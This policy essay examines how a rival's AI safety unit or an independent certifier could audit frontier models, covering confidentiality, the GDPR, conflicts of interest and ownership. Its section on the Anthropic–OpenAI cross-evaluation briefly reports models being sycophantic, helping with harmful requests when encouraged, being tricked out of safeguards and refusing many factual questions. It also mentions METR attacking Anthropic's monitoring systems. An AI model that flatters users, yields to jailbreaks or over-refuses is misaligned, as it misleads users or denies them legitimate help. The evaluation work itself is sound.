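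Their proposal pairs deeper access with tighter confidentiality. Auditors would work on monitored devices or on the company's premises, in secure environments that also stop the company from watching the tests. For the most sensitive material, they suggest using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. The board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

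AVERI's proposal requires auditors to be independent third parties, so it does not support using Company A's unit. Independence matters at Level 2, for example, because training logs and computing records would give Company A a good guide to Company B's research. Brundage and his co-authors also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is sensible for a disinterested auditor, but Company A's unit could ask for a valuable secret and then mark Company B down for withholding it. Rapid independent mediation, which the paper suggests, would be essential here.

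Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. But several of the paper's co-authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work if developers adopted the paper's proposals.

### Protecting the client's secrets

Company B's first protection is its contract with Company A, which should limit the use of Company B's information to the examination and name the staff who may see it. The contract should also forbid Company A from training its own models on the answers of Company B's model, which it can collect even with black-box access. Company B should refuse a "residuals clause", a common term in technology contracts that lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without notes. In return, Company B should promise not to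 keep the unit's test questions or train on them. These terms offer little protection unless each company can detect a breach.

Testing on Company B's premises keeps its files off Company A's computers. Nuclear inspectors work on site for similar reasons. But visitors also overhear conversations and see whiteboards, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take away. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators. An observer might prevent a leak, but would also learn the unit's tests and could make Company B's staff less candid.

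A controlled interface lets the unit run approved operations on the model remotely without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one version in which testers develop their methods on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The interface needs careful design because small pieces of information can reveal more when combined. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access the task requires.

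Secure computing environments can hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a scheme in which the evaluator writes private tests using a mock interface. The tests then run on the real model inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from both parties. The evaluator receives only overall scores, and the operators shut down the enclave afterwards.

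This suits a fixed set of questions better than red teaming, because red teamers need to read one answer before choosing the next attack. It is also hard to do at full scale. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, has tested a similar system with Anthropic and the UK institute, but as of January 2026 only on small models that were not in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

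Someone also has to keep the firewall's logs, and an outside custodian would be safer than either company. Company A could alter the logs, and Company B could learn from them how the unit runs its tests.

After the examination, the unit should delete its copy of Company B's material. The custodian could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period, because a certifier needs evidence to defend its verdict and another auditor may need to repeat the work. The custodian would open that copy only for an appeal or investigation.

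Cooling-off periods keep an assessor away from competing work for a time. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If a firewall keeps assessors out of Company A's product teams for a year, some of what they know will be out of date by the end. Company A would have more trouble stopping them from joining another developer, because California, where many AI companies are based, voids most non-compete agreements.

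### What the assessors remember

Nobody can delete what an assessor has learned about the companies she assesses. Firewalls can restrict whom she talks to, but they cannot stop her from using that knowledge herself, perhaps without realising where it came from, when she plans new research or advises on Company A's own safety work.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors may pose less risk to confidentiality than ordinary employees, whom AI companies regularly recruit from each other. This is a fair point about independent auditors. But an employee who leaves Company B takes knowledge that gradually goes out of date, whereas Company A's unit would keep learning about each new model it examined, usually before launch, while on Company A's payroll.

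The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. If Company A's unit did the same, it would naturally use Company A's models, which could also leave Company B's documents in Company A's records or even its training data. The agents should therefore run inside Company B's systems, and Company A should receive no copy of their work.

### User conversations under the GDPR

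User conversations raise a separate problem because Company B cannot waive its users' privacy just by signing a contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. For example, Company A's unit, based in California, might want to read 50,000 conversations between Company B's model and users in Europe to see how often its safeguards fail.

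A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Company B is the controller of its logs. If it told the unit exactly which conversations to read and what to count, the unit would be a processor, but it would hardly be an independent certifier. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has published guidelines on these roles. One of its examples of a controller is an accounting firm that decides for itself what data it needs for an audit.

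The unit's work would probably count as that of a data controller, and the controller would be Company A because the unit has no legal personality of its own. Company B's privacy notice would have to cover the sharing, and users who asked could normally find out that a competitor had received their data.

Both companies would need a legal basis to process users' conversations. Consent is hard to rely on, because people who misuse a model are the least likely to agree. A legal obligation works only if EU or national law requires the processing. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, which requires that the interest is genuine, that the processing is necessary to serve it, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. Preventing serious misuse is a strong interest, but reading real conversations isn't necessary if invented ones would serve the same purpose.

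People also tell chatbots about their health, religion and sex lives. The GDPR forbids using such data without an additional justification, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Legitimate interests are not enough. Company B should therefore filter out these conversations first, though the filter will miss some.

Under purpose limitation, a company may not reuse personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. When an AI company's safety unit reviews user conversations from another company's service, checking the safety of that service is arguably compatible with the original purpose, but training the AI company's own model on the conversations or searching them for potential customers is not.

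Letting Company A's staff in California read logs stored in Dublin counts as a transfer outside the EU, even if the logs stay there. Company A could join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, although the EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors. It could instead sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether US law undermines them.

Company B could avoid most of these difficulties by running the unit's searches on its own systems and returning only totals, while an independent observer checks that it runs them honestly. But the unit would lose the chance to notice anything it had not thought to search for.

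### Trade secrets and competition law

EU and US trade secret laws protect information that has value because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Company B showed the unit its training methods without a confidentiality agreement, it could lose this protection. With an agreement, it could sue Company A for using or disclosing the methods in breach of the agreement.

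Company B would find it difficult to win. Both systems allow a company to use an idea it discovered independently, so Company B would have to show that Company A's similar method came from the examination. The EU directive also leaves employees free to use experience and skills they honestly gained in their normal work. An assessor's improved sense of which experiments are worth running is a borderline case.

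Competition law can forbid an exchange of information even when both companies want it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn against sharing commercially sensitive information, such as future prices, production plans and capacity. Even a single disclosure by one company to another can break the law. EU law presumes that a company that receives such information from a rival and stays in the market will take it into account. The guidelines recommend clean teams or an independent trustee to reduce the risk.

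In the United States, courts consider what information competitors exchanged and how concentrated their market is. Federal agencies used to offer some reassurance about exchanges through a third party if the data were at least three months old and combined figures from at least five companies. They withdrew that guidance in 2023 and their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies to rely mainly on court decisions.

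The unit doesn't need Company B's prices or customer list to test a model. Launch dates are harder to withhold because the unit has to finish on time, but an independent scheduler could give it a testing deadline without saying when or whether Company B planned to launch. The unit would still see unreleased capabilities, which may be both the danger it is testing for and Company B's main commercial secret, so only staff with no part in Company A's commercial decisions should do the work.

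### When the unit finds a danger

Confidentiality becomes harder to defend if the unit discovers that Company B's model could seriously harm the public. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information AI companies consider intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions. Some contracts let a company stop evaluators from publishing confidential information. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made.

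A company can influence a report without redacting it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face incident, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

Existing law helps only partly. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty falls on Company B, not the unit. US trade secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime or other violation to the government, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. Employees of AI companies complained about this gap in whistleblower protections in a 2024 open letter, as Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*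 reports. The EU directive is broader because it also covers revealing misconduct to protect the public interest.

The contract should therefore settle the matter before testing begins. A workable rule might be:

1. The contract lists the findings that override confidentiality, such as substantial help with biological weapons or evidence that someone has stolen the weights.
2. The unit reports such a finding to Company B's head of safety and its board within 24 hours.
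3. If Company B has not contained the danger and told the responsible government body within a further 72 hours, the unit tells that body itself. It does so immediately if lives are at imminent risk.
4. The unit sends only the information that officials need to understand and check the danger. Company A's managers do not see it.
5. An independent reviewer decides what to withhold from the public. The published version states the conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement.

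The third step adapts a suggestion from Charnock, Williams and colleagues to take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to government. The fifth follows a proposal in Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* to let the company correct facts and point out security risks but not block a finding.

A company that certifies a competitor might gain from a false alarm about that competitor, so officials should check the finding before anyone publishes it, unless the public needs an immediate warning. A penalty for knowingly false reports could also deter false alarms without making staff afraid to report concerns that might turn out to be mistaken.

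### Would companies rather tell a private regulator?

Clark and Hadfield suggest that private regulators may be able to obtain more data than governments can. They argue that companies fear government misuse of their data, whereas commercial organisations can share data under contracts and intellectual property rights. They offer no evidence for this.

AI companies have voluntarily shared models with governments. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. A government institute and a private evaluator each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

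Private evaluators also get limited access to information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI could withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds and choose which staff Apollo met, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce could see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. The article is critical of OpenAI, and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing the company, but these terms come from the announcements.

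Clark and Hadfield are right that governments can deter companies. One option under discussion in Washington in May 2026 would have given the National Security Agency a role in reviewing models, which might worry a foreign developer. That August, the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry feared companies outside the briefing wouldn't take part because they knew too little about the framework. A government could solve this secrecy problem by publishing its terms.

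These cases are too few to show whether companies share more with private bodies in general, but they suggest that developers care about what a recipient, public or private, might do with the information. Reuters found that AI companies worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Company A's unit already belongs to a rival, and clients left the data company Scale AI after Meta, their competitor, bought a large stake in it. Company B might reasonably give Company A's unit black-box access under a strict contract, but it should share its weights, training methods and user conversations only with a government laboratory or an independent certifier that doesn't sell AI models.

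## Who pays the certifier and who chooses it

A certifier that sells no AI models has no rival product to protect, but it still has a conflict of interest if Company B selects it, pays it and can replace it. Suppose the certifier charges Company B $500,000 per examination, and Company B releases three models a year. Refusing to certify a model could cost the certifier $1.5 million a year, and more if other developers hear that it is difficult. The risk of losing this income pushes it towards leniency, whereas Company A's competing unit might be biased towards either leniency or strictness.

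In almost every audit market, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited party does not directly hire the auditor. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends outside verification of AI by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit, but those companies still choose and pay the auditor who decides.

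### Four separate choices

A government can separately change who selects the certifier, who pays it, whether the fee depends on the result, and whether the certifier also sells advice. People often reduce this conflict of interest to who pays.

A company that chooses which certifier's report to publish can bias the published results even if every certifier is honest. Suppose three certifiers each have a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If Company B consults all three about such a model and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

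Company B's payment creates less of a conflict of interest if Company B cannot choose who receives it. A government could charge every developer a levy and pay certifiers from the pool. But if developers chose their own certifiers, certifiers known for leniency would still attract business.

The certifier's fee depends on the result if it includes a bonus for a pass or, less obviously, if Company B pays only for reports it decides to use. Payment in advance solves both problems for the current examination, though the certifier may still worry about getting the next contract.

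Advisory fees can create a bigger conflict of interest than the examination fee. A certifier that earns $500,000 from testing Company B's model and $3 million from advising on its safeguards has much more to lose by refusing certification than if it only did the testing. It may also have to judge its own advice.

### How credit rating agencies came to work for issuers

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. John Moody began publishing ratings of American railway bonds in 1909, and investors paid for them by buying his manuals. An agency that rated borrowers too generously risked losing its readers. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging the companies and public bodies that issue the bonds, probably in part because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

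Regulation guaranteed demand for credit ratings. From 1936, American banks could not hold bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began basing brokers' capital requirements on ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators came to rely on the same agencies. Many investors therefore needed a recognised agency's rating whether or not they trusted it. The SEC recognised very few agencies and had little power to supervise them until Congress passed a law in 2006, which still forbade the SEC to regulate their methods.

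The pressure to be lenient was particularly strong for securities that investment banks assembled from mortgages and other loans, because a few banks brought the agencies so much business. Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, describes how a bank issuing securities backed by mortgages on commercial property (CMBS) could hire only the agencies that offered the most favourable ratings. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares the hiring process to an auction in which each agency's bid is the standard it would require for AAA, the top rating. Published ratings were then biased because investors saw only the most favourable ones and because agencies had an incentive to relax their standards to win the work.

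Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's ratings. From 2000 to 2008, securities assembled from loans were Moody's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often at every rating level. Public finance bonds brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often. The collapse in house prices hit mortgage securities directly, so these figures don't prove that revenue caused the difference.

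Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

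Credit rating agencies often argue that their business depends on a reputation for accuracy. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) examines what Standard & Poor's (S&P) did after a procedural mistake damaged its reputation and shut it out of a large part of the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities for more than a year. S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies rating the same securities, especially on large deals and those from important issuers, and partly recovered its business. Although investors may value accuracy, the issuers chose which agencies to hire. A new AI certifier with few clients would have much the same incentive to ease its standards.

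Reforms after the crisis mostly did not change how rating agencies were selected. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

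Duflo and colleagues tested a much more thorough reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the plant and the regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

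The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
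- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

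The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued, since auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particle limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

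About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the estimated fall, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

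Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomize it separately. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

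### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, auditors could lose their certification and faced limits on repeat appointments, but these safeguards did little while plants still chose and paid their auditors. Many of those auditors seem to have made up readings, which is easier to deter than the unconscious bias that worries psychologists. The experiment therefore shows that better incentives can make auditors do honest work, but provides less evidence about auditors who already believe they are being honest.

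Random assignment is harder when there are few certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can test frontier models. If there are three certifiers, each will probably examine Company B again before long, and the certifiers' staff may hope to work there. Random assignment would still stop Company B from dismissing a strict certifier. Each assignment should probably last two or three years, because learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest something similar for financial auditors.

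Company A's safety unit should not be in the pool of certifiers. If certifiers were paid centrally, the unit would no longer depend on Company B's fees, but Company A would still have a stake in the verdict. Random assignment would make matters worse, because Company B could no longer refuse to let a rival examine its model.

Repeat checks would work well for some AI tests because a second team can test an unchanged copy of the same model, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. On a fixed set of questions, the two teams should get nearly the same score. Red teams' results vary more, but if the second team finds a way to extract dangerous instructions, others can repeat the attack and confirm that the first team missed it. They still won't know whether the first team was lenient, unlucky or less skilled.

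A pattern of misses would be more informative, but it would take longer to appear with so few examinations. If a certifier does five a year and each has a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that nobody will repeat any of them in a given year. A government should therefore repeat most or all of the important tests. A frontier developer could easily afford a second basic audit at the cost AVERI estimates.

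Regulators also have to act on better reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to shut them down. If a government will never delay a frontier model, Company B can ignore an accurate report.

### Paying regulators to be vigilant

A government that controls certifiers' pay must decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this choice for the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players experiment and tend to copy whoever earns more.

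The players are private regulators and AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to be careful or lax. A careful regulator invests in good tools and staff, which lowers its profit by one unit. It has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company in the main example, whereas a lax regulator never catches one.

The companies see how careful their regulator is and then race each other to a valuable market. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is careful. In the main example, an unsafe company develops its system 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. An unsafe company that the regulator catches must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Society would prefer both companies to be safe, but competition makes them unsafe when the regulator is lax.

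The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns under the model's formulas with a payment of 1.2 units.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
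|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties, which pay regulators for catching unsafe companies, fail because some companies are safe only when their regulator is careful. A careful regulator deters these companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and loses money. Regulators then learn to be lax, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a lax one loses it.

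For this to work, the payment *g* must satisfy

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²),

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of lax and careful regulators before the payment, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. In the main example, the difference in profit is 1 and *p*ₗ is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If lax regulators caught half of all unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33.

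Vigilant incentives don't make every regulator careful. If all companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators can become complacent again. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, careful regulators lose money and give up. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this, because regulators then stop slowing companies down where the risks are low and society would prefer speed. They find that a government agency that always enforced strictly would reduce risk more but cause much more overregulation of this kind.

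The model assumes the government can find out later which regulators missed unsafe behaviour. For rare dangers, the government would need its own testers or repeat checks to know when to take the money back.

The model also leaves out much of the client-pays problem, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them shop for a lenient one. It does not include collusion or regulatory capture either. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to regulators who seemed likely to judge them favourably, which is one reason they assume that careful regulators earn less. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), reports that reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakens the benefits, while reducing the number of regulators to ten makes no difference. Frontier AI probably has too few developers to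 get the stronger benefits.

The regulators in the model never mistake a safe company for an unsafe one. A real certifier could protect its vigilant payment by refusing every doubtful AI model, and Company A's unit would have a commercial reason to do so. The government should therefore check refusals and long delays as well as passes. Bounties could also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent unsafe behaviour, as Bova and colleagues note.

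### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

In 2026, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, republished AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay objects to bills and laws under which AI developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, arguing that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. It proposes that governments instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers assess the risk with their own capital at stake.

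Company B would still choose its insurer and pay the premium. But an insurer that underestimated the danger of Company B's model to win the contract might later have to pay for the harm, whereas a certifier that did the same might lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence.

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman defend verification markets in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws creating independent verification organisations (IVOs). They argue that the verifiers, not the developers, would design and run the tests, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities.

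These safeguards prevent developers from verifying their own work, but not from choosing a lenient verifier. Gujarat's auditors were also separate from the plants and from the public bodies that set pollution standards, and the regulator could take away their certificates. A better reply for defenders is to keep the verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. Licensing verifiers doesn't require letting clients hire them, although assigning them at random would remove some of the competition that Hadfield expects to produce better tests.

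Hadfield and Freedman also argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), who support insurance, wrote in comments to a Californian working group that it probably won't work without liability. This makes liability a condition for the insurance proposal, but some plans for verification would limit liability. Ball (2025), for example, would protect certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models. The more claims this protection blocked, the less an insurer would lose by being careless about misuse.

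Insurers also don't know how often AI losses occur or how large they are, so CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents. It also recommends that the government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that would hit many insured companies at once and that private insurers could not absorb. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with a wider compensation scheme.

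An insurer has less reason to prevent a catastrophe when the harm would far exceed what its policy pays. Suppose Company B's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion expects to lose only $2 million a year, so it would not spend $5 million a year on tests that would remove the danger. Insurers can also misjudge risks even when their own capital is at stake. Before 2008, AIG promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, and it needed a government rescue when those securities collapsed.

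Insurance and verification can also work together. CSIS recommends both licensing IVOs and helping insurers, and Kahn reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested insurers could push developers to have independent audits. (AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which may profit from that demand.) If the insurer chose and paid the certifier, the certifier would work for a company that loses money when a dangerous model passes. This would suit common, moderately expensive harms such as fraud or faulty advice. For harms that could cost far more than the policy limit, a public body should assign the certifier and pay it from a levy on developers, because neither Company B nor its insurer would bear most of the cost of a mistake.

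## Separating the unit from its parent

Central payment and random assignment would make a certifier less dependent on its clients, but Company A would still own the safety unit that certifies its competitor, Company B. Only moving the unit out of Company A could change that, and the move may be partial. Some organisations that test AI are departments of a developer, some are businesses that a developer wholly or partly owns, and some have no owner in the industry but still rely on it for staff and access to models.

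### Companies that test each other

In the summer of 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models, with no separation between the researchers and their parent companies. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

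The terms kept the stakes low. The models were already public, so neither company could delay a rival's launch or see an unreleased product. The researchers used the same interface as ordinary software developers, although each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings.

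Anthropic mostly used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. It found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as requests for bomb or drug recipes, when the test's instructions encouraged them to. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

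OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. However, the models were easier to trick out of their safeguards than o3 or o4-mini. They also refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Neither report looks like an attempt to damage a competitor, since each company wrote that the other's models beat its own at something important. But each company also knew the other was about to publish a report about it, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

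The exercise also showed that a test can be unfair even if the tester isn't biased. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software that it had built and optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of the conversations, and Bowman and colleagues think their own software was almost certainly the cause. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions may have favoured Claude, because human testers had developed the attacks against OpenAI's models and OpenAI replayed them on Claude. Both reports warn against precise comparisons between the companies' models, but a certifier has to decide whether a model passes. Company B's model could therefore fail partly because Company A's tools suit Company A's models.

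A commercial dispute broke out before the results appeared. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. According to TechBriefly, those terms forbid using Claude to improve competing products, and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the dispute was unrelated to the safety exercise. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Even so, a certifier that needs to retest a model six months later should not depend on two competitors staying on good terms.

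Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It thinks publishing test materials will often be more practical. Company B could then have an independent evaluator run Company A's tests, without letting Company A's staff examine Company B's model.

### Testing firms that developers own or partly own

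A developer can also buy a testing firm. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a start-up whose tools help companies find security weaknesses in AI applications, including those built on other developers' models. OpenAI said it expected to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software.

Open-source code offers some protection, since users can inspect changes to the tests and maintain their own version if they dislike the changes. But a promise to keep software open does not commit a company to judging competitors fairly. Promptfoo sells testing tools and does not certify models, so it did not need to make that commitment. A certifier would, and its new owner could later change any policy that existed only on its website.

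An independent certifier's contracts should let clients leave and take their confidential files if an AI developer buys the certifier. The certifier's accreditation should be suspended from the day of the sale until the accreditor has examined the new owner. Without these safeguards, Company B might hire an independent certifier in January and find in June that Company A owns both the certifier and the records of Company B's last three models.

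Part-ownership can alarm clients almost as much. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also evaluates models. The shares carried no votes, and Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. But its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board.

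Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, moved to end much of its work with the company. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, although it said it had begun to do so before the deal. These customers had good reason to worry about more than Meta's voting rights, because Scale's work could reveal what a developer was trying to teach its next model, and the person who knew Scale's business best now worked for a competitor.

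Scale's customers could leave because other companies sold similar services. The risk of losing customers would restrain a part-owned certifier only if Company B had another certifier to go to. Meta's stake in Scale was also far above the levels at which American rules on testing laboratories treat a manufacturer's ownership as a concern.

### Former employees and embedded evaluators

METR has no AI company as its parent. Hadfield and Clark write that it grew out of the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them.

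METR's history is evidence that people with the necessary skills will leave AI companies to test models elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether Company A would let a whole unit go, because OpenAI never owned METR and gave nothing up when METR became independent. Hadfield and Clark expect that a legal requirement to hire outside testers would help such non-profits attract larger donations, or lead them to become businesses and raise money from investors. Investors would bring new financial ties, particularly if they also held shares in AI developers.

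Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months but are employed by a separately owned organisation. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic already had some experience of this from the three weeks METR spent attacking its monitoring systems.

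The four-month assessment by Apollo Research that OpenAI announced in November is a big improvement on the few days Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI can still limit what Apollo sees and whom it meets. So embedded evaluators resemble METR in ownership but depend on the host company for almost everything they see.

Evaluators may also come to like the people they work beside. Affinity for a client made the German auditors more lenient, and four months of working together could easily have a similar effect. The evaluator's employer should rotate its staff and assign colleagues who have never worked at the developer to review the findings. The developer should publish a list of the requests it refused, and it should have to give its reasons to an outside body if it wants to end the visit early.

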